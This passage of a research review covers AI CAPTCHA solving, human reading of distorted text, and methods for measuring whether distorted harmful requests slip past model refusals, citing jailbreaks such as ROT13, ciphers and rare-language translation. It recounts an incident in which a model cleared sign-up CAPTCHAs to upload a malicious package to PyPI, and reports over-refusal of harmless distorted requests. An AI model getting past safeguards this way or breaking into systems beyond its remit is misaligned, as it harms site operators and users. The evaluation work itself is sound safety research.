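In *CaptchaMind*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the difficulty came from lack of practice. The Alibaba team wrote a program that generates eight types of puzzle with their answers. Fifty volunteers tried to tell the generated puzzles from real screenshots and were right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. The team then trained a small vision-language model on 16,000 puzzles, first by imitation and then by trial and error. On the types the model was still worst at after imitation, the team rewarded it for marking the relevant parts of the picture before acting.

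The trained model, CaptchaMind, solved 82.9% of 1,600 new puzzles, compared with 47.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the large commercial models. CaptchaMind succeeded 91% of the time when it marked more than three fifths of the relevant regions, but only 16% when it marked fewer than a fifth. This gap may overstate the effect of marking, because simple pictures may make both marking and solving easier. But when the team removed the reward for marking the right regions, success at matching connected icons fell from 71% to 56%, which is better evidence that learning where to look helped.

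Three of the types that *COGNITION* found hard also appear here.

| Puzzle | GPT-5 in *COGNITION* | GPT-5 in *CaptchaMind* | Trained model in *CaptchaMind* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking icons in order | 10% | 67.0% | 87.5% |
| Adding up dice | 0% | 42.0% | 72.5% |
| Matching a rotation | 0% | 3.5% | 86.0% |

GPT-5 did far better on the Alibaba team's icons and dice than on the earlier ones. The team's puzzles looked different, and in the icon task the model received feedback after each click. Clicking in order evidently varies in difficulty, so a website that chose it because of *COGNITION* could find that it stops fewer bots than expected. Matching a rotation was hard for GPT-5 in both studies, but training nearly solved it. Oddly, Gemini 3 Pro scored exactly 0% on the icons, although it counted darts correctly 88.5% of the time in the same test. The zero may have more to do with how the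 model reports coordinates than with what it can see.

The trained model got 71% right on 100 screenshots of real CAPTCHAs. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba tested only the visual part, not behaviour checks or bot detection, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would get into websites.

### A year of moves and countermoves

A website that detects an automated solver can respond by changing the pictures it shows. Salman and Bicakci studied a solver that keeps learning as the pictures change. It starts with a fast detector, published by Plesner's team, that recognizes 13 categories and takes 4 milliseconds per grid square. When the detector has low confidence or doesn't cover the category, the solver switches to a vision-language model, which takes 225 milliseconds but can identify things the detector wasn't trained on. Together, the two models labelled 85.4% of the test images correctly,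 more than either did alone, and the slower model handled only 30% of the images.

Its answers also serve as training labels for the detector. After training on ten pictures of taxis, about two puzzles' worth, the detector recognized 96% of the taxis in small test sets. Only six pictures of boats were available for training, and it recognized just 48% of boats. Most of the taxis were yellow cars on streets, while boats vary widely, from rowboats to yachts. Training on new categories also made the detector lose some of what it had learned earlier.

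The researchers then acted as the website and made small pixel changes designed to mislead the detector. The detector's accuracy fell from 83% to 0%, while the vision-language model's accuracy on the same pictures fell from 78.7% to 75.0%. After the detector trained on the vision-language model's labels for the altered pictures, its accuracy on such pictures rose to 65%. It would have reached 71% with perfectly correct labels. The retraining also lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 83% to 73%.

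The experiment then simulated a year in which the website calculated new changes every month and the solver retrained after each attack. Some attacks cut the detector's accuracy to almost zero. After retraining, its accuracy averaged between 60% and 64% over the year in every version of the experiment. Under attack but before retraining, it averaged 28% when the website could build an exact copy of the detector to practise on, and 53% to 59% when it couldn't. The vision-language model labelled about 30% of the attacked training pictures wrongly, which helped the solver because the website couldn't reproduce those mistakes.

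The result is less bleak for websites than it sounds. Nobody in the simulation attacked the vision-language model, so the 75% shows only that changes aimed at one network did little harm to a very different one. A website that suspected such a model could calculate its changes against both, and it could also switch to another kind of puzzle. The experiment does show that an attack which blinds a solver completely may only last until the next retraining. (Here the attacker retrains, whereas in safety training the defender does.)

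### Letters made of symbols and voices over voices

Chong looked for tasks that depend on abilities people had long before computers, such as seeing a whole shape in scattered parts and following one voice in a crowd. For the visual test, a program drew strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits as ASCII art in more than 50 styles. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received the drawings as either text or images.

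The models never read a whole string correctly, apart from a score of 0.16% for Gemini 3 Flash on images. That is less than one puzzle out of 500, so the score can't be a simple count. Gemini's answers to the images were 55% similar to the correct strings on average, so it was recognizing some of the letters. The ASCII art puzzles require no clicking and have no time limit, which makes them a very clear case of failed perception.

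Chong suggests two causes. A language model receives typed characters as one long row of tokens, so it loses track of which symbols are above which. A vision model may respond to the edges of the small symbols and miss the large letter they form. Neither explanation implies the task is hard in principle. Chong expects that models trained on ASCII art would learn to read it, and the letter-based CAPTCHAs support this view.

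For the test with speech, a computer voice read out a question and the model chose among five answers, so guessing would give 20%.

| Model | Clean speech | Café noise | Random noise | Two other voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Audio Mini | 46% | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Voxtral Small | 73% | 31% | 46% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 50% | 59% | 48% |

These questions need some general knowledge, and even clean speech produced many wrong answers, so only the drop from the first column reflects difficulty making out the speech. The drop is large, but a bot that passes 48% of the time would still get in after a try or two. Chong ran neither test on people, and some people might also find the overlapping voices hard to follow, particularly in a second language.

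### A strong model at a sign-up page

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises and left them connected to the internet by mistake. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an account to do this, and the sign-up page had CAPTCHAs.

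Anthropic released the full 1,022-page transcript, and journalists noticed that much of it concerned those CAPTCHAs, though they disagree about how much. mindilot's *Anthropic* (2026), a Turkish news report, puts it at 150 pages, about a seventh of the transcript, while Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA*, writes that the CAPTCHAs took up hundreds of pages and most of the model's reasoning. The Turkish report also says the model failed to get past the CAPTCHA, but according to Anthropic, it did register, and 15 systems installed the package.

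The model read the distorted letters on the page without difficulty. According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), it struggled with a puzzle that asked for the odd animal out, spending a long time comparing two nearly identical crocodiles and searching for the outline of a cat among gorillas. Even after the model learned to choose correctly, the site rejected its answers because it took more than two minutes and the puzzle expired. It passed once it began deciding faster. Press coverage quoted in Schneier's *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026) adds that at one point the model did not detect that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window.

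The model had trouble perceiving the crocodiles and interacting with the new window. The expired answers involved both kinds of problem, because the model took so long to classify the pictures that it ran out of time on the page. People in the 2023 study needed well under a minute for most puzzles, so a two-minute limit would hardly affect them. The limit is still a weak defence, because models get faster and this one found a way around it within a single run, although one run can't give a success rate.

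The transcript also doesn't show what the newest models can do, and neither do the benchmarks, which tested nothing newer than GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 models. Schneier mentions unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. One commenter on the post could not get past level four, which asks for vegetables.

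## Which distortions people read easily

People often get distorted-text CAPTCHAs wrong, even though the text is designed for people to read. CAPTCHA researchers mostly counted right and wrong answers. Psychologists who study reading also measure how long it takes, often with an eye tracker, because a reader can understand a sentence and still find it hard to read. A struggling reader's eyes stop at more points, stay longer at each and move back more often.

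"Easily" should therefore cover accuracy, speed and the range of readers. A reasonable standard is that about nine in ten readers understand the text on the first attempt, as CAPTCHA designers wanted, and that reading it takes at most 50% longer than normal. Both cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. They should also hold for people other than university students, who were the readers in most of these experiments.

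### Scrambled letters

The scrambled-letters meme, a paragraph of jumbled words, spread across the internet in September 2003. It mentioned Cambridge University, but staff at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a Cambridge institute with a large group studying language, knew of no such research there. They eventually traced the idea to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at Nottingham University, which found that randomizing the middle letters of words had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding. One fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a page.

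The paragraph's rule fixes only the first and last letters of each word, but the paragraph has other features that make it easier to read. Words of two or three letters can't change, so most of the grammar survives. Letters tend to move only a short way, and a jumbled word often keeps roughly its original sound (*toatl* for "total"). *The 'Cambridge email'*, from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, rewrites the paragraph's opening as "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery", which also obeys the rule. The unit's researchers scrambled three news items under the same rule too, and the last, which contains *magltheuansr* ("manslaughter"), is much harder to read.

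Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much jumbled letters hinder reading. Thirty students at the University of Durham read 80 sentences while a device tracked their eye movements. The researchers swapped letters in every content word of more than four letters, about 40% of all words. Here the library sentence shows the three kinds of swap.

| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
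|---|---|---|---|
| None | The library opens at nine on Saturday | 255 | |
| Inside the word | The lirbary oepns at nine on Satruday | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | The librayr opesn at nine on Saturdya | 189 | 26% |
| At the beginning | The ilbrary poens at nine on Asturday | 163 | 36% |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half of them said they had not understood a few of the words. People can evidently understand the message without understanding every word. Rayner and colleagues point out that the true slowdown is probably greater, because they left many words intact. They also swapped only neighbouring letters, whereas the internet rule lets letters move much further in long words, so the 11% figure doesn't apply to freely scrambled text.

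The first and last letters of a word matter more than the others because each has a neighbour on only one side, which makes it easier to identify and harder to misplace. Swapping either one with another letter therefore disrupts the reader's best evidence for the word. Compound words are also harder to read when a swap crosses the boundary between their parts, so *susnhine* is harder than *sunhsine*.

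Context explains much of the rest of people's ability to read scrambled words, and it helps that few English words differ only in the order of their inner letters. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* counts 1,372 such words among nearly 1.1 million distinct word forms in a large collection of British English. Some are very common, such as "form" and "from", so the ambiguity still arises in about 2.6 million sentences. A language model that saw the rest of the sentence unscrambled picked the right word 96.6% of the time. A person reading a fully scrambled sentence has fewer clear words to use as context. For example, *The sprehas had ponits and patles* could be about sherpas with pitons and plates, or shapers with points and pleats.

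The internet paragraph explained all this by saying that people read words as wholes. The outline of a word may help a little, but the unit's researchers cite an experiment with very faint print that suggests people don't read this way. How well people read a word depended entirely on how well they could identify its individual letters. If they recognized whole words, long ones should have been easier to make out, since they contain more information.

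### Replaced letters

Replacing letters slows readers far more than moving them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced the inner letters of words (*pncblem* for "problem") and rose to two and a half times normal when they replaced letters at the beginning (*qroblem*). Letters that looked quite different tripled or quadrupled the time. Readers also understood less, except when similar-looking letters replaced the inner ones.

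Digits seem to be an exception. In *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008) tested 52 Spanish students who had never learned "leet", the practice of replacing letters with look-alike digits. A string such as *M4T3R14L* appeared for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for the students to notice. The word MATERIAL followed, and they pressed a button to show whether it was a real word. People answer faster if the hidden string has already made them think of the word.

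After *M4T3R14L* the students answered only 4 or 5 milliseconds later than after the word itself, a difference small enough to be chance. Letter-like symbols, such as € for E, worked just as well. The second experiment also included replacements that did not look like the missing letters. Average response times were 563 milliseconds after look-alike digits, 599 after other digits and 607 after wrong letters. So the digits work because they look like the letters they replace. A wrong letter may slow readers more than a wrong digit because it suggests other words, which could also be why *pncblem* is so slow to read.

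This doesn't show that people can read a page of leet at normal speed, because the students never had to read a disguised word deliberately, and the real word always followed. Perea and colleagues also suspect that the effect would weaken if a word contained several digits in a row or only digits, because readers might see a number.

Needless accents barely hinder reading either. In the experiment reported in *Rëâdīńg wõrdš wîth ōrńåmêńtš*, people looked for a particular letter in words such as *ãmîgô*. They were slightly less accurate than with plain words but no slower.

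Besides digits and accented letters, thousands of characters from other writing systems resemble Latin letters to some degree. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) tested which substitutions remain readable, using more than 12,000 characters from over 100 scripts. They collected human judgements in a dataset called LEGIT. Paid online workers saw two altered versions of an English word, without the original, and chose the more legible one or marked both or neither as legible.

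Three workers judged each pair in the test set. All three gave the same answer for 49.1% of pairs, and two of the three agreed for another 43.6%. That is good agreement for a question with four possible answers, especially since the researchers deliberately made later pairs hard to tell apart. People mostly agree on what is legible, except in borderline cases.

The number of replaced letters was a poor predictor of legibility. A formula that used only the share of letters replaced and each replacement's rank in the list of look-alikes classified 68% of words correctly as legible or not. A model trained to judge the image of the word got 87% right. A rule such as "change no more than two letters" therefore doesn't ensure that a word stays legible, because one badly chosen character can make it harder to read than several well-chosen ones.

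The workers only had to declare a word legible, not type it, so some could have been confidently wrong. Seth and colleagues left out words of fewer than four letters for this reason, giving the example of "man" altered to "ban", which looks perfectly readable. Short words are therefore riskier than long ones when letters change, although they are safer when letters move. On the other hand, the workers saw each word alone, and people could probably read more of the altered words in a sentence.

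### Missing letters, missing spaces and odd capitals

Text messages offer a natural test of reading without vowels, although they also use other shortcuts. In Kemp's *Texting vs. txtng* (2010), 61 Australian students read two messages aloud from a phone, one in ordinary English and one with about 70% of its words shortened, in the style of "Plz 4giv me". The shortened message took nearly twice as long to read. Only eight students read it without a mistake, compared with 48 for the ordinary one, and 40 made two to four mistakes in its roughly 40 words.

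Readers of such messages rely on consonants, sound and context. The 8 in *l8* ("late") stands for a sound, whereas digits in leet look like the letters they replace. Four of the 13 students who saw *l8* misread it. Dropped vowels caused trouble in *dnt* and *shl* ("don't" and "shall"), but initials caused the most, because a reader who doesn't know that *brt* means "be right there" is unlikely to work it out.

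Farrell and Lyddy (2012), in *Assessing the Processing Costs of Reading Textisms*, object that real messages are far less dense, with under 20% of their content shortened. That is a fair criticism of the experiment as a study of texting, but dense distortion is what matters here. They also review a 2009 experiment by Perea's group, which tracked the eye movements of skilled Spanish texters. Textisms still slowed these readers despite their practice, and words respelled by sound slowed them more than words with letters left out.

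Removing the spaces between words makes reading about 40% to 70% slower, according to earlier research summarized in *Reading without spaces* (Mirault, Snell and Grainger, 2019). Readers use spaces to tell where to look next and where each word begins and ends. Even Thai readers, whose language is written without spaces between words, benefit when researchers add them, so the benefit isn't just a matter of habit.

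Mirault and colleagues gave French students seven-word sentences, then asked whether a particular word had appeared. The students answered correctly 98.5% of the time when the sentences had spaces and 89.8% of the time when they didn't. Swapped letters added 67 milliseconds to the time spent looking at each affected word in spaced text and 83 milliseconds in unspaced text. Two distortions together can therefore slow reading by more than the sum of their separate effects, although the difference here was small.

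MiXeD capitals also slow reading substantially, according to research cited by the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit. They change a word's outline but keep every letter in its place.

### Warped, tilted, blurred and tiny letters

People seem to read warped words without conscious deduction. In *Deciphering CAPTCHAs*, Hannagan, Ktori and colleagues (2012) flashed warped words too briefly for deduction and found that readers still processed them efficiently. They concluded that the earliest stages of word recognition already tolerate bending and shifting. *Top-down feedback normalizes distortion in early visual word recognition* attributes part of this tolerance to knowledge of the word itself, which would help less with the random strings in many CAPTCHAs. In the 2005 Microsoft tests, accuracy fell steeply once warping passed a certain level.

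Tilting did little harm in the same tests. Slattery and Rayner (2009), in *The Influence of Text Legibility on Eye Movements During Reading*, found that people read two decorative fonts more slowly than Times New Roman but understood all three equally well.

People can read small type only if its strokes stay visible. In the overlaid images made by İncidelen and colleagues, people read 99.7% of the thinly outlined texts at full size, but only the softly shaded texts stayed legible after shrinking. Blur also removes fine detail first, so it should erase thin strokes before thick ones. The ten participants had unlimited time and could sit as close to the screen as they liked, so they may have read some of the texts slowly.

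### How much a sentence can take

Most of these experiments used one kind of distortion at a time. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, tested a mixture on 20 people. Each person judged 30 short texts containing one to three small changes, such as a typo, a doubled word or a verb in the wrong tense. On average, they judged 94% of the texts understandable and unchanged in meaning.

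The participants could see the original text, which makes almost any distortion look readable. The 94% figure therefore shows that light errors rarely change the meaning, but it is weaker evidence that people would have understood the distorted text without the original. It also can't be generalized to a text with an error in every word.

Changes to whole words did far more damage. Each person also judged 20 texts with words deleted, reordered, negated or replaced with supposed synonyms. They found that 49% of these texts were no longer meaningful, and that another 12% were meaningful but had a different answer to the task. Such edits are not readable distortions, even when every remaining word is spelled correctly.

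### Who is reading

*Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* notes that most research on moved letters has used young adults. Even among the students in Kemp's experiment, better readers and frequent texters made fewer mistakes with shortened messages.

Scrambling probably makes reading harder for people with dyslexia than for other readers. In *Dyslexic Readers Improve without Training When Using a Computer-Guided Reading Strategy*, participants with dyslexia left out, replaced or misplaced letters when they read made-up words, and they made the fewest errors on the first letter. Scrambling puts more letters out of place, and a swap at the beginning of a word moves the letter they read most accurately.

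Some people with low vision have lost their central vision and must read away from the centre of gaze. Crowding, the difficulty of recognizing letters when others are close by, is worse there. *A New Font, Specifically Designed for Peripheral Vision* describes a font that improved recognition of letters and words in peripheral vision but did not improve reading performance. Touching letters, missing spaces and thin strokes are likely to make text unreadable for these readers at milder levels of distortion than for others.

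The largest gap in the evidence is about second-language readers. The experiments by Perea, Mirault and Kemp tested only people reading their first language. Someone with a smaller vocabulary can guess less from context and has a weaker memory of how each word should look, so distortions probably disrupt second-language reading more than the experiments measured in native speakers.

The table orders the distortions by roughly how much they hinder skilled readers. The studies measured different things, so neighbouring rows could easily change places. The position of digits is the least certain because the experiment did not time whole sentences. Free scrambling, look-alikes from other scripts and warping have no fixed place because each ranges from easy to unreadable. The table omits mixed capitals for lack of a figure.

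| Distortion | Cost to people | What readers rely on | Easy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless accents | Slightly less accurate at finding letters, no slower | Letter shapes | Yes |
| Look-alike digits and symbols | About 5 milliseconds a word at most, in a test with hidden words | Letter shapes | Probably |
| Letters tilted up to 45 degrees | At least 99% of characters read | Letter shapes | Yes |
| One to three small errors in a text | 94% judged understandable, with the original in view | Context and intact words | Yes |
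| Decorative fonts | Slower, with equal comprehension | Letter shapes | Yes |
| Neighbouring inner letters swapped | 11% slower | Outer letters and context | Yes |
| Last letters swapped | 26% slower | First letters and context | Yes |
| First letters swapped | 36% slower | Remaining letters and context | Borderline |
| No spaces | 40% to 70% slower | Recognizing each word in turn | Borderline |
| Dense text-message shortcuts | Nearly twice the time, with errors by most readers | Consonants, sound and context | No |
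| Similar-looking wrong letters | 2 to 2.5 times the time | Letter shapes and context | No |
| Different-looking wrong letters | 3 to 4 times the time | Remaining letters and context | No |
| Thin outlined letters in a 64-by-64-pixel image | Nobody could read them | Nothing usable | No |

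## Telling a safety failure from a reading failure

A test of refusals has to show that the model can read a distorted request, even when people can read it easily. The formal definition of a CAPTCHA helps because it uses separate quantities for reading by people and reading by machines.

### The CAPTCHA definition in reverse

Von Ahn and colleagues define the *success* of a person or program as the probability that the test accepts its answers. A test is (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of people have a success greater than β. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.9, at least 95% of people would each pass more than 90% of the time. If a program's success exceeds a third number, η, someone could use it to solve a hard AI problem, meaning one that no current program solves and that AI researchers agree is hard. The test's code must be public, and only its random choices stay secret.

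For distorted text, the test selects an image *i* and a transformation *t* that people easily undo. The test-taker sees the result, *t*(*i*), and must give the word in it. The definition sets no time limit, but von Ahn and colleagues note that a test that takes people very long is probably useless. They add that only experiments can establish α and β.

To test refusals instead, the part about people can stay as it is, since it describes legibility. The part about programs has to be turned round, and a condition about refusal added. A distortion is then of interest if:

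- at least a share α of people recover the meaning with a probability above β
- the model does harmless tasks in the distorted form nearly as well as in the clean form
- the model complies with more of the harmful requests it understands when they are distorted

Von Ahn and colleagues disregard any program that does no better than always guessing the most common answer. Comprehension scores need the same caution, because a model that can't read any of the text still scores about 25% on four-choice questions by guessing.

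### Four kinds of request

Checking the last two conditions takes harmful and harmless requests, each in a clean and a distorted form.

| | Clean form | Distorted form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Normal ability and normal over-refusal | Comprehension, and refusals caused by the odd form |
| Harmful request | Normal refusal | Refusal under distortion |

The *safety gap*, calculated from the bottom row, is the share of understood harmful requests that the model answers when they are distorted, minus the share it answers when they are clean. The top row shows how much of the distorted text the model understands and whether it has started refusing everything that looks strange.

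Ideally, the same requests appear in both columns. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) builds its tests from matched versions of each request. Two versions count as equivalent if they have the same core meaning and are equally harmful. A system is safe across a set of pairs if a safe response to one version guarantees a safe response to the other, so a single pair with different outcomes is enough to fail the standard.

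Matching also reveals differences that averages hide. Broomfield and colleagues sent harmful requests to models of the GPT-4 generation either in one message or spread over several. The average success rates were close, at 21.0% and 24.1%. But of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when spread out and 8.3% only in a single message. Some of these mismatches could be chance, because a model may answer the same request differently from one time to the next. Sending the clean version twice would show how many mismatches to expect by chance.

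### A worked example

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests, first clean and then distorted, with these invented results:

| Form | Refused | Not understood | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Distorted | 60 | 25 | 15 |

The raw attack success rate rises from 5% to 15%. But the 25 requests the model didn't understand don't test whether it would refuse. It answered 15 of the 75 it did understand, or 20%. The safety gap is therefore 20% − 5% = 15 percentage points, rather than the 10-point difference between the raw rates.

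The difference matters most when models improve. If a later model could read all 100 distorted requests but was no better at refusing them, it would answer about 20. The raw rate would rise by a third with no change in the safety training, and someone who looked only at that rate might conclude that the training had become worse.

The 75 understood requests may not be typical of the 100. They might be shorter, for example, or about milder subjects. With matched pairs, the tester can look up how the model treated those same 75 requests when they were clean. If they include all five clean requests that it answered, the clean rate is 5/75, or 6.7%, and the gap is 13.3 points. If they include none, the gap is 20 points. Because of chance, 15 answers out of 75 could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 30%.

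### Refusing the form instead of the harm

The example so far treats all 60 refusals as signs that the model recognized harm. Harmless requests can test this assumption. Suppose the model refuses 2% of the harmless requests it understands in clean form and 20% of those it understands in distorted form. The extra refusals can't be a response to harm, so the model must be reacting to the distortion.

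The model presumably refuses some harmful requests for the same reason. Assume that the form triggers a refusal with probability *f*, whatever the request says. The model then answers 0.98 × (1 − *f*) = 0.80 of the harmless requests, so *f* = 18.4%. It answered 20% of the harmful requests, so without this reaction it would have answered 0.20 ÷ 0.816 = 24.5%, or about 18 of the 75 instead of 15. The correction is small because the model would have refused most of the harmful requests for their content anyway.

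The loss of judgement is larger than that correction suggests. In the clean form, the model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, a difference of 93 points. Among the distorted requests it understands, it refuses 80% of harmful ones and 20% of harmless ones, a difference of 60 points. A model that refused every distorted message would have no safety gap, even though it would not be distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

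Real models have come fairly close to this. When Broomfield and colleagues put harmless requests into unusual picture formats, refusal rates ranged from 13% for GPT-4o to 69% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had the lowest attack success rate of the six models, and much of its apparent safety may have come from refusing the format. The test didn't include plain-text versions of the harmless requests for comparison, but these were everyday tasks, such as drafting a thank-you letter, that the model would be very unlikely to refuse in plain text.

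### Working out what the model understood

The 25 in the "not understood" column is the hardest number to obtain, because a model's response doesn't always show that it misread the message. Wei and colleagues labelled responses by hand. They recorded a refusal if the model refused to engage with the harmful content. Otherwise, they labelled the response "unclear" unless it was both harmful and on topic. That label covers responses from a model that could make no sense of the message, as well as responses that describe a bath bomb when the request was about a bomb.

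Most of the responses in a test can be labelled "unclear". One of their codes, ROT13, replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. Few people can read it, so it isn't a readable distortion. GPT-4 complied with 16% of their 32 harmful requests in ROT13, refused 22%, and gave unclear responses to 62%. It complied in five of the 12 clear responses, or 42%. Twelve responses are too few for a reliable rate, but 16% is clearly a poor measure of how well GPT-4's refusals worked in that code. For Claude v1.3, 91% of responses were unclear, which left only three to judge.

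Wei and colleagues also applied each jailbreak to one harmless question whose answer is "unicorn". This can expose a complete failure to read, but a single question can't measure how often a model understands.

Broomfield and colleagues instead gave a second AI model the plain English request and the response, and asked it whether the response showed understanding. A refusal could count as understanding if it fitted the request. They tested harmful requests written in a word-substitution code and spread over several messages, some of which also asked for the answer in a letter cipher. Across all requests, the attacks succeeded almost equally often with the cipher (23.7%) and without it (24.5%). Among requests judged to be understood, they succeeded 54.1% of the time with the cipher and 26.7% without it. The cipher seems to have made the model much less able to follow the request but also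 much less likely to refuse it, and these effects cancelled out in the overall rates.

The 54.1% is probably too high, however. An answer that carries out the request shows that the model understood it, but a bare "I can't help with that" doesn't show whether it did. If the judge counts some bare refusals as misunderstandings, those refusals are left out of the calculation and the success rate among the remaining requests goes up.

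Estimating comprehension from harmless tasks avoids this bias. If the model can do 75% of harmless tasks in the distorted form, and nearly all in the clean form, it probably understands about 75 of the 100 harmful requests as well. Dividing the 15 answers by 75 again gives 20%. This works only if the harmful requests are no harder to read than the harmless ones, so the two sets need similar lengths and vocabulary. It also can't identify which harmful requests the model misread. Using both methods is probably best, and a disagreement between them is a reason to doubt the result.

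Automatic judges of understanding and attack success can give badly inconsistent results. Broomfield and colleagues found that models understood only 2.83% of instructions shown as pictures of Welsh and Tamil text, compared with 44.82% when the text was typed. Yet they reported an attack success rate of 8.58% for the pictures, about three times the rate of understanding, even though a model can hardly carry out an instruction it hasn't understood. Part of the discrepancy may come from counting an attack as successful if it worked in any of three runs, but at least one of the judges probably made many mistakes.

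### Answers that comply and don't help

A model may also understand a request and attempt it, but produce nothing useful. The *StrongREJECT* benchmark takes this into account. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) developed it in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* after trying to reproduce a jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

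Their benchmark has 313 harmful requests and an AI judge that decides whether a response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.625. Any refusal gets zero, and so does a response with the lowest rating for both qualities.

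Souly and colleagues compared the scores with five people's ratings of 1,361 responses. On average, their judge scored responses 0.01 too high. String matching, which counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, scored them 0.48 too high, nearly half the scale.

StrongREJECT is a good measure of how much help an attacker gets, but it is less suited to finding out why an attack failed, because a refusal and a complete misreading both score zero. Souly and colleagues separated the two causes by testing 37 jailbreaks in two further experiments. The first used harmful requests to Dolphin, a model retrained to remove its safety training, so lower scores had to reflect lost ability rather than refusal. The second used 171 harmless exam questions, which GPT-4o had no reason to refuse. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to reduce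 the quality of the answers most.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss on tasks with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless subjects such as school arithmetic, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

(accuracy before − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ accuracy before.

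The second accuracy includes only questions that the model did not refuse. The tax reached 92% for a method that repeatedly rewrites the request, but was almost zero for some other methods. A jailbreak's tax was not clearly related to how often it succeeded, and larger models did not have a smaller tax.

One test used arithmetic problems reworded to be about bombs and similar subjects, which Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused. The odd wording could itself have caused mistakes, so the test also had a version about unicorns and other harmless subjects. It included only problems whose unicorn version the model solved. Harmless requests in distorted form serve the same purpose in the four-part design, because they show how much the distortion reduces the model's performance when there is nothing to refuse.

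None of the eight jailbreaks in that study was a readable distortion, and the accuracy loss from mild misspelling may be much smaller. By the same formula, GPT-5.4 lost only 5.5% of its accuracy on harmless reasoning problems when one word in ten had swapped letters.

Whether a useless answer counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. If six of the 15 answers in the worked example were too vague or inaccurate to use, the model would still have failed to refuse 15 times, so the safety gap should include all 15. An estimate of danger should include only the nine usable answers.

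### Judges that disagree

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much a jailbreak's success rate can depend on the judge. They tried eight jailbreaks on three small open models. Translation into rarely used languages had a success rate of 96.0% when they searched the responses for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to an AI judge with StrongREJECT's instructions. It ranked first among the eight methods on the first two measures and last on the third.

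The researchers read 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because the model took translation to be the task. These are reading failures, but a search for refusal phrases counts them as successful attacks. A distorted request could easily produce a similar failure, such as a reply that only corrects the spelling.

The classifier wasn't consistently more lenient than the AI judge. For a jailbreak based on fictional scenarios, the classifier reported a success rate of 0%, while the AI judge reported 37.3%. Without human labels for the responses, nobody can tell which was more accurate.

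If a judge makes the same errors on clean and distorted requests, those errors largely cancel out in the safety gap. In the worked example, a judge that mistook one in 20 non-compliant responses for compliance would add about five to the clean count and four to the distorted count. But misread requests produce odd responses that are probably harder to judge, so the errors are unlikely to be equal. People should check a sample of responses to each kind of request, including some to requests that the model misread.

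Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on the method of attack, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling of responses, as well as on the model. Two published rates for the same model and distortion may differ because of any of the other factors.

### One success among many attempts

Repeating the test helps a website that uses CAPTCHAs tell people from programs. If a program passes one puzzle with probability η, it passes *m* fresh puzzles in a row with probability ηᵐ, so a program that passes 10% of the time passes two in a row only 1% of the time. People also fail more often when they have to pass every puzzle, so von Ahn and colleagues allow the test to accept anyone who passes more than a set number out of *m*. The table shows the effect if people pass a single puzzle 90% of the time and programs 10%.

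| Rule | People pass | Programs pass |
|---|---|---|
| One puzzle | 90% | 10% |
| Both of two | 81% | 1% |
| At least two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| At least three of five | 99.1% | 0.9% |

Von Ahn and colleagues call this *gap amplification*. With enough puzzles, any advantage that people have over programs can become almost complete. The number of puzzles needed grows roughly with 1 ÷ (β − η)², so an advantage half as large requires about four times as many. Repetition can't help where people have no advantage, as seems to be the case with reCAPTCHA's photographs. It also leaves the share α unchanged, so a person who can't see the puzzles will fail however many there are.

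For a model under attack, repetition works in the attacker's favour. An attacker needs only one harmful answer, and the model has to refuse every time. The chance of at least one success follows the same formula as for a CAPTCHA solver with three tries, now with *N* attempts that each succeed with probability *p*:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

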